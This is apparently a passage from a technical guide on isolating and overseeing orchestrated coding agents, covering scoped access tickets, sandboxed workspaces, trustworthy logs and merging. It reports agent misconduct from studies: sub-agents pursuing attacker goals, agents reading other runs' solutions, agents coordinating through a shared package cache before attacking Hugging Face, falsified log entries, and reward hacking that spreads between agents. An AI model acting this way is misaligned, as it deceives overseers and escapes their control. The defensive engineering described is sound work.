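The orchestrator proposes the access for each ticket. A policy program then compares the proposal with the orchestrator's own grant and issues the ticket only if the proposed access falls within that grant. Muruaga also assigns this comparison to infrastructure outside the agent, since an orchestrator that certifies its own tickets could certify one with overly broad access.

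A ticket that copies the orchestrator's entire grant would still pass a subset check, because every set is a subset of itself. So the evaluator reads each ticket for access the task doesn't need. It also confirms that no ticket grants write access to the tests, criteria or verdicts, or read access to the hidden tests.

Most of that check can happen before the orchestrator writes any tickets. If the operator leaves the hidden tests out of the orchestrator's grant, the narrowing rule keeps them out of every ticket below it. The remaining check is for indirect routes, such as a tool that runs any command or a shortcut inside a writable folder that leads to the tests. The evaluator can use the ticket's access to try a harmless write to the test folder, which the enforcement program should refuse.

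The operator must issue separate grants to the orchestrator and the evaluator. If the orchestrator issued the evaluator's access, the narrowing rule would let the evaluator read the hidden tests only if the orchestrator could read them too. The orchestrator could also cut off the evaluator by letting its own token expire.

### When a label decides who gets access

An orchestrator may give a sub-agent more access because of the name attached to it. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, using 1,890 tasks in which an orchestrator worked with four sub-agents. One sub-agent had a risky goal, such as following an attacker's instructions, and the other three served the user. The orchestrator couldn't change files itself, so every change went through a sub-agent it had authorised. The display could show each sub-agent's model, its price tier or whether it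 belonged to the orchestrator's own model family. This information was true in some tasks, false in others and hidden in the rest. Mao and colleagues collected 27,826 valid runs from 16 combinations of orchestrator and agent software.

In the eight combinations that used OpenCode, orchestrators obtained the risky sub-agent's response in 25.9% of tasks with true family labels and 74.6% with the labels reversed. The share of tasks in which they gave that sub-agent some of the work rose from 62.3% to 77.7%, and the share in which its response determined what happened rose from 18.1% to 25.3%. The labels may not account for all of these increases, because in the paper's worked examples the group of models behind the labels also changed.

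Orchestrators still acted on the risky response in 72.0% of cases where another sub-agent contradicted it, averaged over the 16 combinations. Such contradictions were fairly rare. Mao and colleagues counted 760 runs in which the risky sub-agent kept control despite one. They used a model to label the runs, and its labels matched experts' labels reasonably well on a sample of 96.

They also tried three defences with one orchestrator model, Minimax-M3, in three agent programs. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measurements, although the harm left at the end of a run rose slightly in two programs. Proving that the labels were genuine increased that harm in all three, probably because it made orchestrators trust the labels more. Requiring a check before any change helped in two programs but mostly made results worse in the third, where the orchestrator seldom received a safer response to compare.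 The requirement also raised the time per task in OpenCode from 153 to 341 seconds.

A ticket's access should depend on the task, not on which worker receives it. The operator can label the workers A, B and C for the orchestrator and keep a private record of which model each one uses. The enforcement program still checks each worker's key, which proves which worker holds the ticket without revealing its model to the orchestrator. The drawback is that the orchestrator can no longer pick a stronger model for a harder part, but it can mark a ticket as difficult and the operator's rule will assign the model.

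### Tickets that are too narrow

Refusing too much can be as harmful as allowing too much. Xu and colleagues compared two ways of enforcing the user's limits. In one, the agents passed a policy down the hierarchy and could only narrow it at each handoff. This stopped every reserved action, but it also blocked up to 54.5% of the calls that the work required, and completion fell by as much as 36.3 percentage points. The delegating agents couldn't predict what later agents would need, so they removed too many permissions.

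In the other, a separate agent wrote one policy from the original request, and a monitor outside the hierarchy checked every call against it. This method blocked at most 3.5% of the required calls and reduced reserved actions with every set of models, but didn't eliminate them. The test made the method look somewhat better than it would in real use, because the researchers' software automatically approved every call the monitor asked to confirm. A real user would sometimes refuse or take an hour to reply.

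These results suggest that long chains of narrowing are risky, including chains of IETF-style tokens. But the export job has only one or two handoffs, and the operator writes the orchestrator's grant from the customer's request. Before issuing a ticket, the policy program can also check for obvious omissions, such as a required output that the worker has no permission to write.

Some tickets will still be too narrow. For example, the endpoint worker may need to register the new address in `src/routes/`, which its ticket doesn't mention. It should report the refused call and stop, not look for a way around it. The orchestrator can propose a wider ticket if its own grant covers that folder. Otherwise it asks the operator. If workers keep being refused the same call, the operator should change the standard ticket, because people who face constant refusals tend to start granting everything.

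### Revoking and re-issuing tickets

Niyikiza's draft omits revocation so that tokens can be checked without contacting a server. A thief who also has the worker's key can therefore use a stolen token until it expires. Revocation is easy to add in a system with one operator, because every call already passes through the enforcement program. The program can keep a list of revoked tickets and refuse any call made under them or under tickets derived from them. If some workers run where the program can't receive updates, *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* recommends recording the longest acceptable delay before a revocation takes effect.

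Short-lived tokens limit that delay. If a two-hour ticket used eight 15-minute tokens, a worker that the operator wanted to stop would keep its access for at most 15 minutes. One-minute tokens would shorten the delay further, but the ticket would need 120 of them. Creating a token takes only about 5 millionths of a second in Dantuluri and Sundi's program. The main drawback of re-issuing is the interruption when a worker has to wait for someone to decide on new access, so routine renewals within the same ticket should be automatic.

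A change to the criteria also leaves every open ticket referring to the old digest. When criterion 9 changes to let in support staff, the operator can re-issue the database query's ticket by updating only that reference. The tickets for the permission check and the endpoint need closer review because criterion 9 applies to both.

Revoking a ticket doesn't undo what the worker has already written. If the operator revoked it because the criteria changed, the evaluator can test the existing patch against the new ones. If the operator revoked it for misuse, the orchestrator should discard the patch and issue a new ticket from the baseline.

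## Executing in isolated workspaces

A ticket limits what a worker may do, but it gives little protection if another worker can change the same files. Suppose the workers on the database query and the permission check run at the same time in one folder. If one is halfway through an edit, the other's tests can fail for reasons unrelated to its own code. If both save the same file, the second version replaces the first. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* points out that the agents don't notice the overwrite.

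*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li et al., 2026) reviewed 1,062 runs in which Codex, Claude Code or Kimi Code could start sub-agents, and found 804 coordination problems in 650 of them. The largest group, 267 problems, came from shared files or a shared environment. In one run, two sub-agents each deleted and recreated the same temporary folder, so one continued with the other's test data. In another, a sub-agent replaced the system's copy of git, and later git commands in that run used the replacement.

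Giving each agent its own copy makes such collisions detectable. In ten trials described in *Aegis OS* (2026), two agents changed the same fee calculation in conflicting ways. When they wrote to one shared file, the system detected none of the lost edits. When each agent had its own copy and a program compared the copies before saving, the program caught all ten conflicts.

### Worktrees, containers and small virtual machines

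A git *worktree* is an extra working folder attached to a repository. Each worktree has its own files, its own current branch and its own index, which lists the changes waiting for the next commit. It shares almost everything else with the repository, according to the Git Manual's *GIT-WORKTREE(1)*. Creating a worktree is nearly instant because git doesn't copy the history. But git does copy every current file, and *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) argues that this wastes a lot of space in projects with model weights or database snapshots. A copy-on-write file system avoids the waste by copying a file only when a worker first changes it.

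Worktrees keep workers from accidentally overwriting each other's files, but a worker can still open another worker's folder if its account allows that. Containers hide other workers' folders and processes. A small virtual machine also runs its own kernel, so a worker that exploits a flaw in that kernel must still escape the virtual machine.

| Workspace | What each worker has to itself | What it costs |
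|---|---|---|
| Git worktree | Files, index and current branch | Almost no set-up time, and disk space for one copy of the files |
| Container | Also processes, temporary folders and installed programs | An image to build and keep up to date |
| Small virtual machine | Also the operating system core | More memory, a slower start and a whole system to maintain |

*Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026), a benchmark on updating tests, used worktrees because they were much lighter than a container for each project and separated the tasks well enough for its purposes. Worktrees are reasonable when the code is trusted and nothing nearby is off limits to the worker. The export job has hidden tests and customer data to protect, so it needs at least containers. Virtual machines make sense for workers that run code from strangers, or when an escape would do serious damage. These recommendations are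 engineering judgment, since the experiments below compare separate folders with shared ones, not one kind of barrier with another.

### What workers still share

Even virtual machines can leave workers connected. The operator has to go through each resource that more than one of them can reach.

| Resource | When workers share it | How the operator can separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Repository data | Always with worktrees, otherwise if a container or machine connects to the same repository | Give each worker its own clone and collect its patch |
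| Package caches | When workers download software through one service | Fill the cache before work starts and make it read-only |
| Credentials | When workers use one account or the operator passes in the same key | Keep a separate credential for each ticket in the enforcement program |
| Model-provider storage | When one account holds every worker's saved sessions or uploaded files | Use separate accounts or projects, and turn off storage that the job doesn't need |
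| Network services | When workers can reach the same database, queue or website | Allow only the ticket's destinations and copy the service where possible |

An operator who needs independent answers can't rely on agents to leave saved sessions alone, even if they very rarely search them. *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) reviewed about 43,000 records of agents at work and found 72 in which an agent had searched the coding tool's session store for similar sessions. Other agents tried to open solutions from parallel runs. File permissions stopped them, but all the agents could still use the same temporary folder. The paper's conclusions held when the runs were repeated in minimal containers with the problematic tools turned off.

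Some services can't be copied. *CoAgent* (2026) gives production databases and active computing clusters as examples, and describes an agent reading a component's state while another agent was still repairing it. If the workers have to use a live service, the orchestrator should let only one of them change it at a time and keep the others from reading it until the change is finished. The export job avoids this problem because its test database contains a few made-up records, so each worker can have a copy.

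### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

The clearest evidence that separate machines aren't enough comes from an incident in July 2026. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark, each meant to work alone in a sandbox, a closed-off environment for running code. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the three work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the other is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

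The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through an internal service that supplied software packages to all the sandboxes. Between 8 and 13 July, these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had been given impossible tasks by mistake. The investigators thought the agents together reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

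Workers can pass messages through any service that lets one worker change what another reads. A package cache therefore has to be read-only for workers in practice, so that their requests cannot alter its contents even indirectly. The operator should also test workspaces in pairs, because a test of one sandbox can show that it has no access to the open internet and still miss a route to another sandbox.

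The impossible tasks are another reason to let a worker stop and report when it can't complete a ticket. The operator should investigate the report before assigning the same ticket to another worker.

### Experiments with separate and shared workspaces

In *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, Geng and Neubig (2026) tested whether instructions could replace separate folders. A manager agent divided each job among several engineer agents. In one version, each engineer had its own worktree. In the other, they shared a workspace, and the manager gave them different files and warned them not to interfere with each other. The jobs came from PaperBench, where agents reproduce research papers in code, and Commit0-Lite, where they write Python libraries that must pass a set of tests.

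| Arrangement, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | PaperBench score | Commit0-Lite score |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 57.2 | 53.1 |
| Several agents, shared workspace | 55.5 | 56.1 |
| Several agents, separate worktrees | 63.3 | 59.1 |

Separate worktrees did better than a shared workspace on both Commit0-Lite and PaperBench. On PaperBench, the shared workspace was slightly worse than having no team. Geng and Neubig attribute this to the lack of a ready-made file structure, which made it harder for the manager to assign work that didn't overlap. The three-point difference on Commit0-Lite could easily be chance, but the PaperBench result is a good reason not to rely on instructions when the boundaries between tasks are unclear.

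A second experiment seems to show the opposite. In *AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, 2026), agents built a financial ledger alone or in pairs, and a language model scored the results from 0 to 1. Pairs in a shared workspace, with a tool for claiming files before editing them, averaged 0.669. Single agents averaged 0.544, and pairs in separate workspaces averaged 0.456.

However, the software merged those separate workspaces crudely. When both agents had written a file with the same name, it kept only the later one, so one agent's main server file could silently replace its partner's. A proper merge would have stopped and flagged the conflict for a decision. The samples were also small, with 14 runs for the claiming tool and 12 for the separate workspaces. The experiment therefore supports merging carefully and giving each file one owner, which the writable paths in a ticket already do, but it gives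 little reason to put the workers back in one folder.

Practitioners seem to hold a similar view. Of the 14 interviewed for *ParallelPilot* (2026), 11 divided their code and tasks so that parallel agents wouldn't touch the same outputs. One practitioner used worktrees and branches, while another kept to a single branch because working with several became confusing. A third practitioner accepted the overlap and resolved conflicts afterwards.

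Isolated workspaces do not always make a job finish sooner. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), four agents in separate worktrees finished 3.2 to 3.9 times as fast as the estimated time for running them one after another. They were searching for algorithms along separate branches and rarely had to wait for each other. Geng and Neubig's engineers were building one product, and with Sonnet 4.5 their teams took longer than a single agent and cost two to four times as much. The Commit0-Lite score rose when the team grew from two engineers to four, then fell when it grew to eight.

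Even when parallel work helps, the benefit may be small. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) found that sub-agents raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points on randomly chosen tasks, at up to 3.8 times the cost of one agent. Those sub-agents shared a container and a workspace, so the figures don't measure how isolated workers would perform. For the export job, the orchestrator could reasonably run the query and the permission check in parallel and leave the endpoint until both are ready.

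### Anthropic's C compiler project

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, describes a much larger job that used separate containers. Sixteen agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler could build a working Linux operating system core on three types of processor, though on one of them it still relied on an existing compiler for one part of the start-up code. It also passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

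Each agent worked on its own clone of the code in its own container. When it finished a piece of work, it merged the others' changes into its copy and sent the result to one shared repository. There was no orchestrator. An agent claimed a task by adding a small file to the repository, and if two agents claimed the same task, git forced the second to pick another. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them.

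This worked well while there were hundreds of failing tests to choose from. It stalled when the agents began compiling the Linux kernel, which was effectively one enormous task. Although the agents worked in separate containers, they all ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so running 16 agents was no more useful than running one.

Carlini got the project moving again with GCC, an established compiler. A new test program compiled most of the Linux files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with the agents' compiler. If the result failed, the fault was somewhere in the files the agents' compiler had handled, and the test program could narrow it down. Each agent could then look for different bugs in different files. An orchestrator can similarly provide a stand-in when a ticket depends on unfinished work. For example, if the permission check were late, the endpoint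 worker could start with a stand-in that accepts one made-up user and refuses everyone else.

### Setting up the workspaces

An operator may believe that a workspace is isolated when it isn't. *DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026) is a benchmark of whether coding agents remember facts from earlier sessions, with hidden tests to check the answers. An audit of the first run found that agents could read outside their worktrees. The model that judged the sessions could also run from the repository's main folder, which put the hidden tests and reference solutions within reach. Singh stopped using the run as positive evidence. The scores were unreliable once the answers were reachable, even without proof that an agent had read them.

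In later runs, each agent started in a new container that held its task's worktree and a read-only copy of the model login. The container did not include the hidden tests, reference solutions or logs. If the container wasn't available, the software recorded an isolation failure instead of running the agent without one. Singh also planted a file outside the containers and confirmed that the agents and the judge could not read it but could still do their work.

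The containers had network access, which the agents needed to reach the model, so Singh claims only that the files were isolated. The containers also lacked Python, so the agents couldn't run the project's tests. This was true for every system in the benchmark, but leaving Python out would be a bad choice in ordinary work, because a worker that can't run its sample tests will return more broken code.

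For the export job, the set-up could go like this:

1. The operator builds an image from the baseline commit, with the programs and packages the tickets need.
2. For each ticket, the operator starts a new container from that image and adds only the ticket's inputs. Everything outside the writable paths is read-only.
3. The operator gives each container its own temporary folder and its own copy of the test database, then blocks every other network destination. Calls to the model go through the enforcement program.
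4. The enforcement program begins a log in a place that neither the orchestrator nor the workers can write to.
5. A short trial attempts to read a planted file outside the container, write to a neighbouring workspace, pass a message through each shared service and run a sample test. Only the last should succeed.
6. If any part of the trial gives the wrong result, the operator repairs the set-up before the worker starts.
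7. When the worker finishes, the operator saves its patch and the patch's digest, then deletes the container.

A failure at step 5 is not evidence against the worker, just as a broken gate is not evidence against a candidate. The operator should run the trial for every new image or change to network settings, because one extra shared folder can defeat the other isolation measures. The overall procedure is engineering judgment, but the trial and the refusal to start without isolation follow Singh's design.

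### What the orchestrator watches

The orchestrator watches progress, budget and scope. Watching progress mostly means checking that enough time remains to use the results. In a run that Li and colleagues describe, the main agent had 40 minutes to rebuild a command-line tool. After 17.5 minutes, it handed 22 commands to 20 sub-agents and then waited for all of them, assuming they had two hours. Two reported back before the deadline stopped the other 18, and the main agent never combined or tested any of the work. The program passed 92 of 440 tests.

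Each ticket should therefore expire well before the job does, and the orchestrator should collect each result as it arrives. If a worker fails, someone has to take over its part. Li and colleagues found 42 cases in which this did not happen.

To control spending, the orchestrator compares the cost so far with the work returned and stops opening new tickets while it still has enough money for the merge. The most common problem in the same study, with 154 cases, was launching so many sub-agents that they used up the resources needed for essential work. The evaluator's budget should already be set aside so that the orchestrator can't spend it.

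To check scope, the orchestrator lists the files a patch changes and compares them with the ticket's writable paths. If the container works properly, all the changed files will be within those paths. A file outside them means the isolation has failed, so the orchestrator should report the failure to the operator and not just remove the file.

### A worker's report is a claim

When a worker reports that the permission check is finished and all tests pass, the orchestrator knows only what the worker wrote, which may be honest but wrong. Lyu and colleagues describe an agent that declared its rebuilt database tool complete, though the tool passed only 47% of the hidden tests. The agent had stopped once its own checks passed, but those checks covered too little. When the researchers added an instruction to try out every part of the original program first, an agent working alone reached 75%.

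A missing report isn't good evidence that a sub-agent produced nothing, either. In the command-line job, the deadline stopped 18 sub-agents, but five of them had already saved code for their commands.

Evidence has to come from something other than the worker's own account. For the permission check, the evidence is the patch itself, identified by its digest, and the results of tests that someone else ran on it. The worker's report is still useful for deciding what to check, especially if the worker mentions a doubt or a skipped test. The orchestrator can pass the report on as the worker's statement but should never turn it into a line such as "tests: pass".

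### Logs that the evaluator can rely on

An execution log should list each tool call with its arguments, result, time and cost, and each network request, including those the enforcement program refused. If the worker keeps this log in its own workspace, it could alter the entries, so the log is no more trustworthy than the worker's own report. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained falsified entries, though all the cases they saw were small. The agents explained the falsifications by referring to the automated scorer, which they thought would read the transcripts.

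Storing the log elsewhere prevents a worker from changing an entry later, but the entry may still contain false output from inside the workspace. The evaluator should compare some entries with an independent source. For instance, if the log shows that a sample test passed, the evaluator can rerun the test on the saved patch. It can also check entries against the network records, which come from outside the container.

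The evaluator can read every log when there are three workers, but with hundreds it has to read a random sample, in addition to checking every refused call. If 7% of logs contain a false entry and the evaluator always recognises one, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of *n* logs is roughly 1 − 0.93ⁿ, or 52% for 10 logs and 89% for 30. The real chance is lower because evaluators miss some false entries, so finding none in ten logs is weak evidence that the rest are accurate.

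The evaluator shouldn't coach the workers while it reads their logs. If it told the worker on the permission check how to fix a fault, it would later be judging its own advice, and a detailed hint could reveal a hidden test. It reports a breach to the operator, who can revoke the ticket, and leaves helping a stuck worker to the orchestrator. It's also sensible to have one session read the logs and a fresh one test the patch, since a worker's explanations could persuade a reviewer to excuse a fault.

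### When workers see each other's accepted work

Workers must share some work, because the endpoint worker needs the finished query and permission check, but bad work may spread along with good work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this risk in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting the way the work is graded.

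The agents received programming problems from *ImpossibleBench*, each with one faulty visible test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular test inputs and told agents they could stop and explain if the task was impossible. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass by breaking those rules.

Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, each agent could read its teammates' code from the previous round, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Most experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, but other OpenAI models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. However, Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often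 than GPT-5.5, so choosing a particular model is not a reliable defence.

A third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the team record was still empty and gave them no example to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of the agents working alone with that sentence in their instructions, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 agents who had an empty team record and instructions without the sentence. A ticket should therefore state that the frozen criteria decide acceptance and that the sample tests are only there to help.

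Catching a cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. When an AI reviewer controlled the labels, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 workers who then saw a cheat went on to cheat themselves. In another experiment, 96% of agents copied a cheat marked as accepted, and 68% still copied it when a line was added to report that an audit had reversed the decision. Agents could still learn from the rejected code how to pass a test that honest code could not.

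Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. After three rounds, 12% of agents were cheating when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, compared with 30% without warnings. In a separate test with small teams, 20% of agents cheated after one warning if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record already marked it as accepted.

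These rates come from programming problems with a deliberately faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Ordinary jobs should have far less cheating, especially if the evaluator has already run the sample tests on a known good solution. But that check can miss a faulty test, and a single accepted cheat influenced most of the agents that saw it.

Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. In the export job, the evaluator would run its hidden tests on the query and permission check patches before the orchestrator lists either as an input to the endpoint ticket. The endpoint worker would then get only those two patches from the other workspaces. Keeping rejected patches out of its container seems sensible, though Vaid did not test whether removing them stops the copying.

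Each ticket should also start in a fresh session. When agents moved to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. If a worker reports that a sample test is wrong, the operator should hold back every patch that relies on that test until the evaluator has checked it.

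## Merging the work and recording where it came from

Once the workers have finished, the operator has a saved patch for each ticket. The evaluator may already have tested some of these patches, but nobody has tested the combined files. The orchestrator has to merge the patches and leave a record that lets the evaluator trace every change to a ticket.

### The merge procedure

In the export job, the merge could go like this:

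1. The enforcement program checks each patch against its saved digest and lists the files it changes. If any file lies outside the ticket's writable paths, the merge stops.
2. The orchestrator rebases each branch, which means replaying its changes on top of the current baseline. This matters when other changes entered the application while the workers were busy.
3. The orchestrator combines the branches one at a time, starting with those that others depend on. Here the order is query, permission check, endpoint.
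4. If git reports a conflict, the orchestrator stops and gets it resolved under a separate ticket.
5. A fresh container runs the application's full test suite and every sample test on the combined files. The hidden tests wait for the accept phase.
6. The operator's software records the digest of the combined files next to the test results. Any later change to the files creates a new candidate, which goes back to step 5.

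The tree identifier that git already computes is a suitable digest for step 6, because it depends only on the files and their names. A commit's identifier also covers its message, author and date, so it can change when the files don't. The record should also name the container image, because the same files can behave differently with another version of a package.

The procedure is based on engineering judgment, but there is good evidence that branches go stale. *AgenticFlict* (2026) simulated merging agents' pull requests into their base branches and found that 27.67% conflicted, as reported by Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026) in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*.

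Separate writable paths don't fully prevent conflicts either. Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026), in *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, examined 167 conflicts between pairs of agents' pull requests. In 79 of them, the two agents had changed no file in common. These conflicts probably arose because the branches had started from different commits, so merging them also brought in changes that neither agent had made. The researchers managed to rebuild 48 of these pairs on a shared starting commit, and all 48 then merged cleanly. A trial merge took a median of 0.02 seconds, so the orchestrator can try every pair of branches as soon as the patches arrive.

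### When two correct branches fail together

Suppose the customer's decision to let support staff download the file arrives while the endpoint worker is busy. The worker's container still has the old permission check, `can_export(user)`, which returns true or false, so the worker writes `if can_export(user):` before the line that sends the file.

Meanwhile, another worker revises the permission check to return "customer", "support" or "refused", so that the audit log can show why someone got the file. The example is in Python, which treats any non-empty text as true in an `if` statement, so the endpoint treats "refused" as permission.

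| Code under test | Authorised user | Unauthorised user |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint with the old permission check | Gets the file | Gets an error |
| New permission check alone | "customer" or "support" | "refused" |
| Both branches merged | Gets the file | Gets the file |

Both branches passed their checks correctly, and git merges them without a conflict because they change different folders. A demonstration with an authorised user would also succeed. But every customer can now download the file, and only a test that requests it as an unauthorised user would show this. The endpoint's earlier verdict applied to the endpoint with the old permission check, which the merge replaced.

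*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* describes three kinds of conflict, of which semantic conflicts are the deepest. A textual conflict is the kind git detects. A build conflict appears when the combined code won't compile, for example because one branch added a required input to a function that the other branch calls without it. In a semantic conflict, the code merges and compiles but does the wrong thing.

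*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) reproduced such failures with 12 helper functions from Django, a Python web framework. A scripted patch renamed a helper, gave it a new required input or changed what it returned. GPT-5.5, which had not seen that change, wrote a second patch that used the helper. In 105 of 108 runs, the merged code failed tests that each patch passed alone.

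The same researchers also had agents separately redo the tasks from 417 pairs of real Django pull requests that people had reviewed and merged. They found only one interaction failure in 834 runs. Development and review had probably already made those tasks compatible, whereas the scripted changes were designed to cause failures, so neither figure estimates how often failures occur in ordinary jobs.

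The first results were misleading because each patch was run only against its own tests, while the merged code was run against both patches' tests. Some faults already present in a patch therefore appeared to come from the merge. An operator could easily make the same mistake. When the merged code fails a test, the orchestrator should run that test on each branch alone before deciding which ticket to reopen.

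Xia and colleagues also gave the agent a short, accurate message describing the other change, which rescued 82% of the runs. In the export job, the orchestrator can do the same by re-issuing the endpoint ticket with the new permission check as an input. The ticket should state exactly what `can_export` returns.

### Why conflicts multiply

With *k* branches there are *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs that could conflict, so 10 branches make 45 pairs. If each pair has an independent 2% chance of conflict, the chance of at least one is:

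1 − 0.98⁴⁵ ≈ 60%

The 2% is only an illustration. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* took one pair of pull requests from each repository, both from the same kind of agent and open at the same time, and replayed the merge between them. Of 601 pairs, 19.8% had a textual conflict.

| Branches | Pairs | At least one conflict, at 2% per pair | At 19.8% per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6% | 48% |
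| 5 | 10 | 18% | 89% |
| 10 | 45 | 60% | Over 99.9% |
| 20 | 190 | 98% | Over 99.9% |

An orchestrator that assigns separate folders should do much better than the last column shows, because those pull requests weren't necessarily planned to fit together. Real conflicts also cluster around a few frequently edited files, so the chance of having none is somewhat higher than the formula gives. However, these figures include only conflicts that git can detect.

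Merging branches one at a time doesn't reduce the number of pairs that could conflict, but it spreads the conflicts across separate merges. If each pair has a 2% chance of conflicting, the tenth branch has about a 17% chance of conflicting with at least one of the nine before it. If it does, the orchestrator can identify which branch to look at.

Mixing models among the workers may not increase merge conflicts. Pairs of pull requests from different kinds of agent conflicted 41.7% of the time, about twice the rate for pairs from the same kind. But when the researchers later compared both kinds of pair within the same 60 repositories, the gap shrank to 26 conflicts for mixed pairs against 17 for same-kind pairs, which could be chance, and they no longer claim that mixing leads to more conflicts.

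### Experiments on separately written code

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents two compatible features to add to the same code, which required changing overlapping or related parts. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent building both features. In a smaller trial on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

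The agents could send each other messages. This reduced merge conflicts, because they told each other which lines they were editing, but it didn't significantly improve success. One pair agreed carefully on who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use, so their patches merged and then failed.

Newer models still have this problem. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on pairs of feature requests. When the two features had to share an interface, one agent handling both requests succeeded 86% of the time, while two agents working in parallel, unaware of each other, succeeded 57% of the time. When the requests needed incompatible edits to the same code, the rates were 62% and 16%. Telling each agent that the other existed made no significant difference.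 Letting them exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss, partly because agents read messages late or didn't follow designs they had agreed to.

In both studies the agents worked without a coordinator on tasks chosen because they conflict, so a planned job should fail less often, but planning doesn't prevent every failure. In one run that Lyu and colleagues describe, a sub-agent called another's module with an input it didn't accept, and 34 tests failed until a third sub-agent fixed it. The easiest protection is for the orchestrator to decide shared interfaces before it issues tickets, since agents seem poor at agreeing on them in conversation.

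### Whoever resolves a conflict becomes an author

Many conflicts need no new code. Subramanian and colleagues compared 1,469 conflicting fragments with the code the projects finally used. The later version matched exactly in 49.6% of cases and the earlier one in 28.4%. In 23.8%, neither version matched, nor did the two joined together, so somebody had to decide what the code should do.

An orchestrator that makes such a decision has written part of the product, so its edits need the same review as a worker's. They go in a separate commit under their own ticket, which lists the files the orchestrator may change. If the enforcement program blocks the orchestrator from making edits, the orchestrator has to give the merge ticket to a worker, preferably one that wrote neither branch.

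Git also allows a merge commit to contain changes that were in neither branch, so an orchestrator could add a small "fix" there that no ticket covers. The evaluator can find these edits by repeating the merge with git alone and comparing the results, since any difference is new code that someone added during the merge.

The agent with the merge ticket needs the acceptance criteria as well as the conflicting files. *The Specification Gap* (2026) describes two agents that wrote parts of one program. One stored its records as lists and the other as dictionaries, and an automated check correctly reported the conflicts. A merging agent that had the full specification produced code that passed 30 of 31 tests, while code from one that had only the two versions and the list of conflicts passed 2. This was a single task, but the result makes sense because a list of conflicts doesn't show which version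 is right.

Agents should leave some conflicts for the operator to settle. SmolForge's *High-Throughput Agents Need a Routed Monorepo* describes six Codex sessions working in separate workspaces on one platform. One session changed how the server recognised logged-in users, while another moved page-building to the server. Together, the changes raised the question of whether the server should now build pages containing private data, which neither session had been asked to decide. If the export job raises a similar question, the orchestrator should pass it to the operator.

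Two of the sessions also each created a database change numbered 0009, because both saw 0009 as the next free number. An orchestrator can prevent such clashes by reserving numbers in the tickets.

### Cursor's integrator

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has changed its mind about whether to give merging a separate role. In January 2026, Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* described agents that worked for close to a week on a web browser and wrote over a million lines of code. At first, all agents had equal status and claimed tasks through a shared file. They held locks for too long, so twenty agents did about as much work as two or three. They also avoided difficult tasks. Cursor then divided the roles. Planners created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue.

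Cursor also built an integrator to control quality and resolve conflicts, but removed it because hundreds of workers had to send their changes through it, Lin explains in *Towards self-driving codebases*. In another version, a single agent planned, assigned tasks, reviewed code, merged it and decided when the job was done. Cursor had removed the judge from that version to keep it simple. The agent failed to merge the workers' changes properly and declared the work complete too early. In the final design, planners wrote no code, and each worker used its own copy of the repository and sent a written handoff to the planner that had requested the task.

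Requiring every commit to be fully correct also slowed the system badly, because many agents rushed to fix the same small error. Cursor accepted a low, steady error rate instead. Lin suggested that such a system needs a final "green" branch, where an agent takes snapshots and repairs them before release.

In January 2026, Lin thought the workers could handle conflicts themselves. Later that year, Lin reported in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that they were bad at it and usually overwrote the other change or abandoned their own. A neutral agent now resolves conflicts for both sides. When agents running on Grok 4.5 rebuilt the SQLite database, the old system had more than 70,000 conflicts in under two hours, and the new one had fewer than 1,000 in four hours.

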